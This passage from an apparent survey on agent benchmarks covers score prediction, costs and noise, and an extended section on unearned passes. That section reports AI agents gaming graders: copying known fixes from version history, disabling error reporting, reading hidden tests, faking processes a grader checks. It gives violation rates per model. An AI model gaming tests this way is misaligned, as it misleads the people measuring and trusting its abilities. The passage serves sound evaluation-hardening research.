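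This success doesn't prove that the questions were predictive because they resembled agent work. The new questions were also harder, with base models scoring between 23% and 53% on the software part, which left more room for differences between models to show. Some of the questions came from SWE-bench Lite, which is drawn from the same benchmark as SWE-bench Verified. The comparison also used fewer models than the one with general tests, because some companies hadn't released the base versions of their models.

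### Predicting success on a single task

An overall score can't tell a benchmark's builders which of their new tasks will be hard. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, try to predict this for coding tasks with item response theory, a method developed for exams. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. Ge and colleagues split an agent's ability into one part for the model and one for the harness:

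P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*m* + *h* − *d*))

Here *m* is the model's ability, *h* is the harness's contribution, and *d* is the task's difficulty. If *m* + *h* is 1, the agent has a 73% chance of solving a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of solving one of difficulty 2. The curve has the same S shape as METR's, but its difficulty values come from the agents' results instead of the time humans take.

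Ge and colleagues estimate the difficulty of tasks that no agent has tried, using the problem description, the project's code, the tests and the reference solution. A language model either rates each task on features such as how much specialist knowledge it requires or turns the text into a list of numbers. A regression then estimates the difficulty from these ratings or numbers.

The predictions are scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. The baselines use only average success rates, and the upper limit comes from fitting the method on data that includes the outcomes it is meant to predict.

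| What is new | Benchmark | Baseline | Best prediction | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Pairing of model and harness | SWE-bench Verified | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Pairing of model and harness | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
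| Whole benchmark | GSO (making software faster) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

The method can predict how a model will do in a harness it hasn't been paired with before, but only if both appear elsewhere in the data. Its predictions for a new benchmark are much weaker, and Ge and colleagues recommend them only as a coarse first estimate.

Information beyond the problem description helped much more on some benchmarks than others. When predictions used a language model's ratings, adding the code, tests and solution raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.85 on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 0.79 to 0.80 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the closest of the four benchmarks to operating-system work.

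The same formula can shorten a real agent test. After each task, the tester updates the estimate of the agent's ability and chooses a next task that the agent has about a 50% chance of solving, since the result of a very easy or very hard task is nearly certain in advance. In a trial with 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, the starting estimate from the model and harness was as accurate as one from about ten randomly chosen tasks. By about 40 tasks, having that starting estimate was no longer an advantage. Such a test costs more than PACE's 100 questions, but the agent still has to fix real bugs, and the test covers the harness as well as the model.

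### When a proxy stops working

A proxy's accuracy depends on new models resembling the ones used to build it. For example, PACE would probably underestimate the SWE-bench Verified score of a model trained to fix bugs but unable to read images, because most of the questions PACE uses for that benchmark are visual. Data from the 14 models used to build PACE could not show that fixing bugs doesn't require vision. Song and colleagues expect larger errors for models with a different design or training method, and recommend updating the pool of models from time to time.

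Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested a milder version of this problem by predicting the scores of 27 models using only models released earlier. With one known score for the new model, the typical error was 9.20 points. It fell to 4.83 points with five known scores and 2.57 with ten. But they counted each known score as a prediction with zero error, which makes the last figure misleadingly low. For a model with 21 published scores, ten of the 21 errors would be zero by definition, so the median would be the smallest of the 11 real errors.

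PACE also can't detect improvements in the harness, because the model answers the proxy questions without one. On HandsOffBench, the best model completed more subtasks with a more capable harness, but a proxy that tests only the model would have predicted the same score with either harness.

A proxy test can also stop predicting benchmark scores if developers try to raise their proxy scores. Training a model on visual puzzles could raise its predicted SWE-bench score without improving its ability to fix bugs, whereas training on SWE-bench tasks may at least make it better at fixing them. Song and colleagues suggest keeping the proxy questions private, replacing them regularly, or drawing a new set for each test. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training on those exact questions, but they can still train on thousands of similar puzzles.

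## Does a pass show that the agent did the intended work?

A grader that inspects only the final state gives the same score to every run that ends in that state. Suppose the builders of the expense-claim task tested their portal with a correct claim and forgot to delete it. An agent that copies the figures from that claim leaves the same records as an agent that reads every receipt. Both pass, but the copying agent hasn't shown that it could file next month's claim.

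Stricter checks of the final state don't always reveal whether an agent did the intended work. Many coding tasks come from real bugs that programmers have since fixed, and the fix serves as the reference solution. If an agent finds and copies that fix, no test of the code can reject the copy without also rejecting the reference solution, so graders can detect the copying only from the log of the run.

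An unearned pass is a run that the grader accepts although the agent didn't do the intended task. *Background*, part of a 2025 series on cheating in evaluations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that a measurement's validity depends on what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. For example, an agent that looks up a bug fix because it believes this is allowed hasn't shown that it can repair the bug itself.

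### Shortcuts, weak checks and memorised solutions

Hamin and Edelman, who introduce the series for NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), divide cheating into solution contamination and grader gaming. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that gives away the answer, such as a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, it passes the automatic check without doing the task the check is meant to test, for example by disabling the part of a program that reports an error.

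An agent can also pass because a check is weak, without trying to exploit it. On MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, one agent had to look up an artwork in an online list. The lookup returned only the page's opening words, but the agent still stated the artwork's place on the list and a gallery number, and it passed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* looked for SWE-bench Pro tests thin enough to pass an incomplete fix. In 9.4% of the tasks, this was the fault that human reviewers chose most often, and an automated review found it in 4.1%. OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks broken, counting faults of every kind, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

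A model that saw a task's solution in training doesn't need to work it out during the run. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified task for 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash gave the line numbers of one change from the task's ID alone. Because GPT-5 had the solutions, a second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

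CAISI separates training-data contamination from finding an answer during the run, which can happen even on tasks written after the model's release. Cutting off web access stops an agent from looking up a fix but not from remembering one. Remembering is also hard to detect in a log, because a model that writes the correct fix straight away may remember it or may be good at fixing bugs.

### An audit of 3,810 passing runs

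A team at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, audited the logs of 3,810 passing runs to find out how common unearned passes are (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*). The runs were in 29 groups, each containing one model's runs on one of five benchmarks.

A program first scans each log for warning signs, such as access to a project's version history, outside websites or files that the grader uses. A language model then acts as the first judge. It reads the log, the submitted work and the grader's output, and labels the pass as legitimate, unearned, or an unearned violation. A second judge challenges that label by looking for a violation if the first accepted the pass, or by checking whether the evidence supports the rejection if it did not. When the two disagree, another model decides. The judges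 treat a pass as legitimate unless they find evidence against it.

A confirmed violation requires direct evidence of three things:

- **Mechanism:** the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation in a specific way, or misrepresented its work.
- **Intent:** the agent knowingly chose to do this, unless the act is deceptive in itself.
- **Grade relevance:** the act affected the score or the submitted answer, or the agent meant it to.

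The artwork answer is unearned. It is not a violation, however, because nothing in the log shows that the agent invented the details to exploit a weakness in the grader or that those details caused the pass.

Two authors labelled 39 runs themselves to test the judges. When the choice was between legitimate and unearned, they agreed on 34 runs (87%), but kappa was only 0.25. Nearly all their labels fell into one category, so two people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 83% of the time. With all three labels, they agreed on 31 runs and kappa was 0.54. One author was consistently harsher than the other, which suggests the line between a legitimate and an unearned pass is partly a matter of judgement.

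The model judges gave the same labels as the authors on all 31 of those runs, but these were runs clear enough for two people to agree on. The two kappa values also imply that almost every run in the sample was an unearned pass, while the judges considered most passes in the full study legitimate. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that the flagged passes were labeled correctly, but very weak evidence about how many unearned passes the judges missed.

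The 29 groups contain about 3,400 passed tasks, counting each task once per model. The judges confirmed a violation on 196 of them and found another kind of unearned pass on 117, about 9% in total. SWE-bench Pro accounts for 138 of the 196 violations, though it supplied only 458 of the passed tasks. The violation rate on the other four benchmarks together was about 2%.

### Rates on SWE-bench Pro

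Luo and colleagues compared models on tasks that several models from the same company had passed. They counted a task as a violation if any passing run on it was a violation.

| Model | Matched tasks passed | Tasks with a violation | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% | 4–25% |
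| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% | 1–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% | 0–4% |

The rise and fall are both too large to be chance. The rise to Fable 5 may be even steeper than it looks, because Opus 4.7 had more opportunities to commit a violation, with three attempts per task while the other models had one.

But the rates don't measure how inclined each model is to cheat, because an agent can copy a fix only if it can reach one. Luo and colleagues kept each group's original settings for network access and version history, and most of the drop in the newest models was in violations that depend on such access. Across all five benchmarks, violations in the category that includes copying known solutions fell from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to one for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model may have stopped looking for fixes, or it may have had access to fewer of them.

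The sample also changes with the model's behaviour, because a task drops out of the comparison if a model stops copying the fix and then fails. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the matched tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. But this explains only a small part of the fall in the violation rate. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, the rate was still 67% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1.

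Unearned passes can reverse a ranking. Of the 70 tasks that both Fable models attempted, Fable 5 passed 52 and Fable 5.1 passed 36. Excluding tasks with confirmed violations, Fable 5 passed 13 and Fable 5.1 passed 32.

Those 13 passes probably understate what Fable 5 could do, because a model that copies a fix might have been able to write one. Evidence comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, Composer. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used a model to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. When Cursor removed the version history and restricted the network, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score, so a fall of 14 points suggests that Opus could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without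 looking up the answer, though it may have remembered some of the fixes. Composer 2.5 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The study is more credible because Cursor had little reason to exaggerate a result that makes its own model look bad.

Jain also found more attempts to cheat when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping, which is another reason not to treat a violation rate as a fixed trait of the model.

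### The test matters as much as the model

The same model can exploit the scoring much more often on one benchmark than on another. According to Luo and colleagues, METR found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 did so in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the difference was partly because agents could see the scoring function on RE-Bench. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone can't confirm that explanation.

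A later experiment suggests that access to the grader helps agents cheat. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told agents to look for ways to cheat on a task that rewards fast code. On two occasions, agents that could read the grader found a way to distort the speed comparison. None of the 49 attempts without access to the grader did.

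Violations were much rarer on *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks whose grader the agent can't see. Language models read all 2,912 runs by fourteen models, and people checked each case that counted. An attempt to exploit the test appeared in 38 runs (1.3%). Eight of those had earned some credit, and removing that credit lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

Part of the gap between 1.3% and 73% comes from what the researchers counted. *OWE-Bench* reports a share of all runs, while Luo and colleagues looked only at passes, where successful shortcuts are concentrated. *Maco-RL* (2026) gives both figures for an early training run on coding tasks. Agents copied exposed solutions in 12% of all runs but in 43% of rewarded runs. Shortcuts can therefore have a large effect on the score even when their rate over all runs is low. Copying can also affect training, because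 the reward reinforces it.

### Repair and re-audit

Luo and colleagues treat the repair of a task as a cycle:

1. Remove the agent's access to the protected information.
2. Replay the recorded shortcut, which should now fail, and confirm that honest solutions still pass.
3. Have agents make fresh attempts at the task.
4. Audit any new passes by the original standard, and return to the first step if one is unearned.

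The first step fails if the tester edits something the agent never uses. In one case study, an agent had copied a later fix from a project's version history. A settings field also pointed to the fix, but the harness ignored that field, so deleting it would have changed nothing. The tester had to remove the fix from the container where the agent worked.

Blocking one recorded route is also not enough, because the same information may be available elsewhere. In another case, a repair blocked access to the version history, and the recorded shortcut failed when replayed. But the container still held a second copy of a hidden test, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. Luo and colleagues removed that copy and reran the task with two models. No attempt reached the protected information, and one passed legitimately.

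Even fresh attempts can miss a leak. If an agent finds a leftover copy in one run out of seven, three new attempts would all miss it about 63% of the time. So Luo and colleagues claim only that no agent they tested got through, and their evidence comes from just three tasks.

In the third case, the repair made the task harder. Three models had to reconstruct a description of an industrial robot, and each found an existing one at a different place online. Blocking those addresses would have left others open, so the researchers cut off outside network access. In three fresh attempts per model, only Fable 5 passed, and only once. If no agent had passed, the researchers would have reported the leak as closed but wouldn't have approved the task for reuse.

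To find shortcuts before ordinary agents do, Zhong and colleagues asked three models to cheat on 1,968 terminal tasks without seeing the graders. At least one model succeeded on 323 of them (16%). Because the models were told to cheat, this figure measures how many tasks allow a shortcut, not how often agents normally take one. Some tasks allow several shortcuts: on one that requires a virtual display, agents faked the installed software, the running process or the report that the grader reads. Blocking one of these methods would still leave the others available.

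The repair method uses three agents. One attacks the grader, another changes the grader to block the attack, and a third attempts the task honestly. The change stays only if the honest attempt still passes, and then the attacker tries again. On a task from KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors, this reduced a stronger model's success at cheating from 76% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, its success fell only from 39% to 17%. KernelBench tasks share one grader, so a fix for one task protects the rest, but each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests, with their own weaknesses.

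Tighter graders can also reject honest work. To save money on KernelBench, the researchers replaced the honest agent with the reference solution. One change to the grader then blocked a legitimate way of loading code that the reference solution didn't use.

Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that a model in training at the AI company Poolside gained about 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend. It had found reference solutions in the version history. After developers removed that history, a review of the runs found further shortcuts.

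### Secrecy against openness

A hidden grader makes it harder for an agent to tailor its work to the checks. On *OWE-Bench*, code written to suit the public examples failed the hidden ones. But a hidden grader can't detect a copied fix, because the copied code is correct. Hidden tests may also add little against cruder cheating. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks and found that a model judge caught clear cases very well, while hidden tests improved detection only minimally.

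Keeping a grader secret also hides its mistakes. Researchers found the many defects in Agents' Last Exam by reading its public grading code, and OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because it had the tasks, tests and fixes. When only the builders can see a grader, outsiders can't tell whether a low score reflects the agent's failure or a faulty check.

Private tasks are the best protection against memorised solutions, and they also prevent an agent from finding the answer online. OpenAI favours them for this reason, though it acknowledges that having experts write and grade new tasks takes a lot of resources. However, outsiders can't repeat the results, and a private task may not stay private, because testing a company's model through its online service requires sending the task to that company. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) puts a different marker in each partner's copy of a task, so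 the owner can tell whose copy leaked if the task turns up in training data, though by then it may be too late to use the task again.

Reviewing logs can reveal that an agent copied an answer, even if the answer passes every test. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that models reviewing logs were more reliable when they were given the intended solution. It recommends using several reviewers and having people check what they flag. Publishing logs lets outsiders review them too. When users discovered that agents could read future fixes in SWE-bench's version history, they could check the published runs to see which scores the leak had affected.

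Publishing every log would expose the private tasks, since the logs contain the questions and often the answers. CAISI suggests sharing logs for a representative subset and keeping the rest of the test hidden. This seems a reasonable compromise, though outsiders would have to trust that the hidden tasks resemble the public ones.

Reviewers can also miss cheating. AISI manually reviews the logs behind all its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them, but warns that more capable models may try harder to hide what they do. Still, for tests based on old public code, log review and a restricted network would probably help more than another set of hidden tests, because copied fixes were the main source of violations.

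How far to restrict the network depends on the task. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline but lets agents in its cybersecurity tests install software and visit approved sites. Jain argues that broad access is fine when the benchmark is meant to measure how well an agent uses everything around a real project. The tester should then state that the score has a different meaning.

### Are freshly generated tests safer?

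Abstract tests avoid some of these problems. A running-sum test can assign new random values to its words every time, so a model can't find the answer online or remember it from training. A weak check is also unlikely, although a grader that looked only at the final total would pass a model whose two mistakes cancelled out. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by checking the total after every turn.

Even with fresh numbers, an agent can pass without using the intended ability. If it adds up the list with a short script, it gets the right answer without showing that it can keep a running total over many steps. To prevent this, the tester has to take away the terminal, which makes the test less like the work agents do.

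A model can also memorise a method that still works when the test items change. For example, the textbook solution to the Tower of Hanoi works for any number of disks. Developers can also use a public generator to produce millions of practice items. A model trained on them might become excellent at calculating running sums but no better at processing expense claims, even if it never saw a test item in advance.

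Sandbox benchmarks can also use fresh items for part of a task, as Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench does with its hidden tests. A builder could change the receipts and account codes in the expense claim for each new release. Copying an old claim would then be useless, but the builder would have to check that the new records agree with one another and that the grader accepts every correct way of filing them.

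## What does a score cost, and how much of it is noise or setup?

Even if every pass is earned, a benchmark score usually comes from a limited number of tasks, each attempted once on one setup. More tasks and runs make the score more precise, but long agent runs are expensive, so most testers accept a noisy result.

### The price of one pass

The cost of running a model once through all 108 tasks is calculated from the per-task costs in *OSWORLD 2.0*. The last column divides that total, which includes failed tasks, by the number of completed tasks.

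| Model | Actions per turn | Cost per task | One pass | Tasks completed | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | several | $72.4 | $7,800 | 20.6% | $350 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | $33.6 | $3,600 | 18.2% | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | several | $25.5 | $2,750 | 13.0% | $195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one | $22.3 | $2,400 | 8.3% | $270 |
| MiniMax M3 | one | $2.4 | $260 | 4.6% | $50 |

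MiniMax M3 is by far the cheapest per completed task, but it completes only five, and paying for more attempts might not help it complete the rest. Extra completions are expensive at the top of the table. Replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 adds about $4,200 to the cost of a pass and completes fewer than three more tasks.

Much of the cost comes from reprocessing the model's history, which the harness sends back with every turn. Opus 4.8 needed far fewer turns when it sent several actions at a time, which lowered its cost slightly, from $76.1 to $72.4 per task.

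The same effect appears on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, where Li, Li and colleagues report an average of 9.8 million tokens and 239 turns per task. That is about 41,000 tokens per turn, far more than a model normally writes in one reply.

Costs on that benchmark range from $3.62 per task for Hy3 to $25.77 for GPT-5.4, or from about $170 to $1,190 for one pass through the 46 tasks. Hy3 uses the most tokens but is still the cheapest because its price per token is low. GPT-5.4 costs more than the stronger GPT-5.5, mainly because it takes 302 turns per task, compared with 208 for GPT-5.5. Together, the study's 782 runs cost about $8,400, slightly more than one pass of Opus 4.8 through OSWorld 2.0.

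These estimates use list prices and assume the full rate for all input. Some providers discount text the model has recently processed, so a tester's actual bill could be much lower.

### The price of building the tasks

A benchmark's builders pay to create its tasks once, and anyone who tests an agent on it then pays for each run. Building OSWorld 2.0 took mostly human labour. Solving every task twice, independently, to test it took around 350 hours, if the average task takes about as long as the median of 1.6 hours. The team also had to write the tasks and graders, copy the websites, and work on drafts that it later rejected.

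Automated generation is much cheaper. Huang and colleagues spent $113.66 generating deep terminal tasks in 136 software environments and accepted 105 tasks, or $1.08 per accepted task. This figure excludes the cost of evaluation and of the many turn-limited runs needed to measure depth. The method also started from environments that other researchers had already built.

Testing candidate tasks can easily cost more than generating them. Li, Li and colleagues started with 120 candidates and ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on them repeatedly to adjust the difficulty. They report a cost of $6.19 per run for that model, so a single attempt at every candidate would cost about $740.

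Faulty tasks also waste money after release. Buchanan and colleagues found that, on the 28 tasks that Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired, failed runs in version 2.0 had used 28.8% of their tokens on work that the repaired version shows to be solvable.

### Sampling error

Suppose the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are a random sample from a much larger collection of similar tasks. A different sample would give a somewhat different score, and the standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. For one run per task, it is:

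SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the completion rate and *n* is the number of tasks. For Opus 4.8, the standard error is √(0.206 × 0.794 / 108), about 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly two standard errors on each side of the score, from 13% to 28%. For Grok 4.5, which passed 28.3% of the 46 tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the standard error is 6.6 points and the interval is about 15% to 41%.

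The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Suppose two agents each complete about half of a benchmark's tasks. If their results were independent, the benchmark would need about 4,800 tasks for a two-point lead to be statistically significant. Running that many tasks would cost nearly $350,000 per agent at Opus 4.8's cost per task on OSWorld 2.0.

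Many published rankings therefore depend on differences that chance could explain. Opus 4.8 scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 on OSWorld 2.0. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5.1 points, so the lead is about 1.5 standard errors. Opus 4.8's 2.4-point lead over Opus 4.7 is less than half a standard error.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

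Because both agents attempted the same tasks, their scores can be compared in pairs rather than treated as independent. A paired comparison uses only the tasks where the agents' results differ.

Suppose two agents attempt the same 108 tasks. Both complete 12 of them, the first alone completes another 10, and the second alone completes another 2, so their totals are 22 and 14. The standard error of the difference falls to about 3.1 points, and if the agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur only about 4% of the time. The same totals would be much weaker evidence that the first agent is better if the two had completed mostly different tasks.

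The overlap matters even more on a small benchmark. Grok 4.5 passed 13 of the 46 terminal tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed seven. Two equally good agents would show a gap at least this large about 3% of the time if Grok's passes included all seven of Sol's, and about 26% of the time if the two had no passes in common. Readers can't work out the overlap from the totals alone, so testers should publish the result for every task.

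### What repeated runs can fix

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was more than 1.5 points even at temperature zero, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

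Scores on smaller benchmarks vary more from run to run. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems. If an agent were equally inconsistent on a benchmark with 108 tasks, its score would have a run-to-run standard deviation of more than three points.

Repeating every run reduces this noise but doesn't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks. In their paper on Thinkingbox, the benchmark of business tasks, Li, Ko and colleagues separate the two sources of error. With *n* tasks and *k* runs of each, the formula is:

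SE² = (*T* + *R*/*k*) / *n*

*T* is the variance in the agent's true success rate from task to task, and *R* is the average variance between runs of the same task. Running each task more times reduces only *R*'s contribution to the standard error. Li, Ko and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times and report a standard error of 1.91 points for Claude Opus 5. With one run per task it would have been about 2.1, so the 19 extra runs per task reduced it only slightly. Kimi-K3 is less consistent between runs, so its standard error fell further, from about 2.2 to 1.55.

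To estimate how an agent would do on similar tasks, a tester should therefore usually spend money on more tasks rather than on repeated runs. Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out. They are also the only way to find out whether an agent can do the same task reliably.

### Passing once and passing every time

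The usual score, pass@1, is the chance that a single run succeeds. A company that lets an agent handle refunds without supervision may care more about pass^k, the chance that *k* runs of the same task all succeed. These are the results for four of the models tested on Thinkingbox:

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
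| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |

The drop from 66.5% to 47.5% for Opus 5 is surprisingly small. If every run of every task had the same independent 66.5% chance of success, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be 0.665²⁰, or about 0.03%. We would then expect Opus 5 to succeed in all 20 runs on none of the 507 tasks, but it did so on 241. Its successes are concentrated on tasks it can do almost every time.

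GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same pass@1, but Astra is much more consistent. On about three quarters of the tasks, it either passes every attempt or fails every attempt. Kimi-K3 passes 476 of the 507 tasks at least once but rarely passes a task on every attempt. Kimi-K3 may be more useful if someone can check the result and try again, while Astra is the safer choice for work that nobody checks.

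The pass^20 figures are slightly high. Li, Ko and colleagues raise each task's observed pass rate to the 20th power, so a task passed in 19 of 20 runs still adds 0.36 of a task to the total. Kimi-K3 would score 13.4% if only tasks passed in every run counted. The figure for Opus 5 already equals that count, so they may have calculated it differently.

Some of the inconsistency could come from the simulated user. Two model judges checked 19,390 of its replies and flagged 6.3% for contradicting the evidence or making an important claim without support. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of these flags, so the true rate is probably lower. But the flag rate ranged from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% in those with GPT-5.2, so the simulated user may have made the benchmark harder for some models than for others.

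The published results also count errors in the model's online service and other system failures as failed runs, although the Thinkingbox software can report sandbox crashes separately. An unreliable connection would lower pass^20 much more than pass@1, since pass^20 requires all 20 runs to succeed.

Measuring reliability this way is expensive. Thinkingbox needs 10,140 runs per model, which is practical because its tasks are fairly short. Twenty passes through OSWorld 2.0 with Opus 4.8 would cost about $156,000.

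### Harness and model settings

A score depends on both the model and the harness, and published comparisons often change both at once. To make fairer comparisons, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built common software for testing agents and ran nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 each. Earlier work had tested at least four of these models with the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

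More reasoning lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons of reasoning settings, which used 2025 models. But Opus 4.8 got its best OSWorld 2.0 result at its maximum reasoning setting, so testers can't assume that either more or less reasoning is better.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that some companies replace a model with a different version without changing its name. Services that resell access to models may provide a compressed version under the same name. Two testers can therefore use identical settings and still test different models.

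The harness can matter as much as the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues compared Codex, OpenAI's harness, with Terminus-2, the standard harness from Terminal-Bench's developers. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. A more capable harness also raised the share of subtasks completed on HandsOffBench.

Even within one harness, the settings can differ between models. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, Claude models used a built-in tool for operating the computer, while the other models wrote code to move the mouse and press keys. Most models could write up to 16,000 tokens at a time, but MiniMax M3 was limited to 8,000. Qwen 3.7-Plus ran with reasoning switched off. The results are useful for choosing between these configurations, but they don't show how the models would compare under equal conditions.

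The Thinkingbox tests used much tighter settings, with medium reasoning effort and at most 4,096 tokens per reply for most models. Newer models that benefit from longer reasoning might do better with higher settings.

### Turn and time limits

A limit on turns affects models differently because some use far more turns than others. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of OSWorld 2.0 whether it was allowed 150, 300 or 500 turns. It averaged 95 turns per task at the 500-turn limit, so most of its runs probably ended well before turn 150. Opus 4.7 averaged 318 turns with one action per turn, so a limit of 150 would have stopped many of its runs.

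Time limits also penalise agents for delays in the test setup. The OSWorld 2.0 harness waits three seconds after every action, which adds about 24 minutes to an average Opus 4.8 run with several actions per turn. Under a 90-minute limit, those pauses would use more than a quarter of the time.

Most failed runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench reach its 90-minute limit. Li, Li and colleagues report that 518 of 660 unresolved runs, or 79%, were still going when time ran out. Those totals appear incomplete, because 782 runs minus 50 passes leaves 732 unresolved. A total of 660 would fit a study of 15 models, without Grok 4.5 and one of the two GPT models that passed seven tasks. Even if none of the 72 missing runs timed out, the share would still be 71%.

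The timed-out runs weren't close to finishing. Each model's average partial score on them was between 0.10 and 0.35, so a few extra minutes probably wouldn't have turned many into passes. But the limit may not have applied equally to every model. Hy3 averaged 176 minutes per task, almost twice the limit, and GPT-5.3 Codex ran in a different harness from the rest.

More than half of failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended at the time limit, so Buchanan and colleagues gave agents up to 32 times as long. The 20-point gap between Codex and Terminus-2 closed for GPT-5.4, and the 30-point gap for GPT-5.4 mini shrank to five points. Terminus-2 had therefore mostly slowed the models down, though the original scores made this look like a difference in ability.

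Time limits can be a legitimate part of a test, since users may not want to wait long. The tester only needs to say that the score measures speed as well as skill, and that speed depends partly on the company serving the model.

### Memory and processor limits

An agent can also fail because its container runs out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes six experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Only the computing resources changed, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit.

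Containers have two memory settings: the amount the system reserves for them and the amount at which it kills them. Under strict enforcement, Anthropic set both to the recommended amount, so even a brief spike in memory use could end a run, and infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks. When Anthropic let containers use three times the recommended amount, errors fell to 2.1%, but the score didn't change by more than chance would explain, since most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway.

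Beyond three times the recommended amount, extra resources made the tasks easier. Removing the limit reduced errors by only 1.6 more points but raised the score by almost four. In total, the unlimited setup scored six points higher than the strict one, equal to about five of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

For example, one task requires fitting a statistical model. Some agents start by installing several large Python libraries, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code for the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. A tight limit therefore rewards methods that use little memory, while a loose one also lets agents succeed with large libraries.

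The effect of memory and time limits depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing both memory and time limits added five to ten points. Most of that gain came from a few tasks that repeatedly ran out of time, including one to build the game *Doom* for a different type of processor.

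Repeating the benchmark on the same machine can't average out a difference like this, because every run has the same limits. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. On a benchmark as small as OSWorld 2.0, sampling error alone justifies a threshold higher than three points.

Anthropic recommends that benchmark builders publish both memory settings and choose a range in which the score doesn't noticeably change. Terminal-Bench used this method to set the time, memory and processor limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

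### Cheaper ways to get a useful answer

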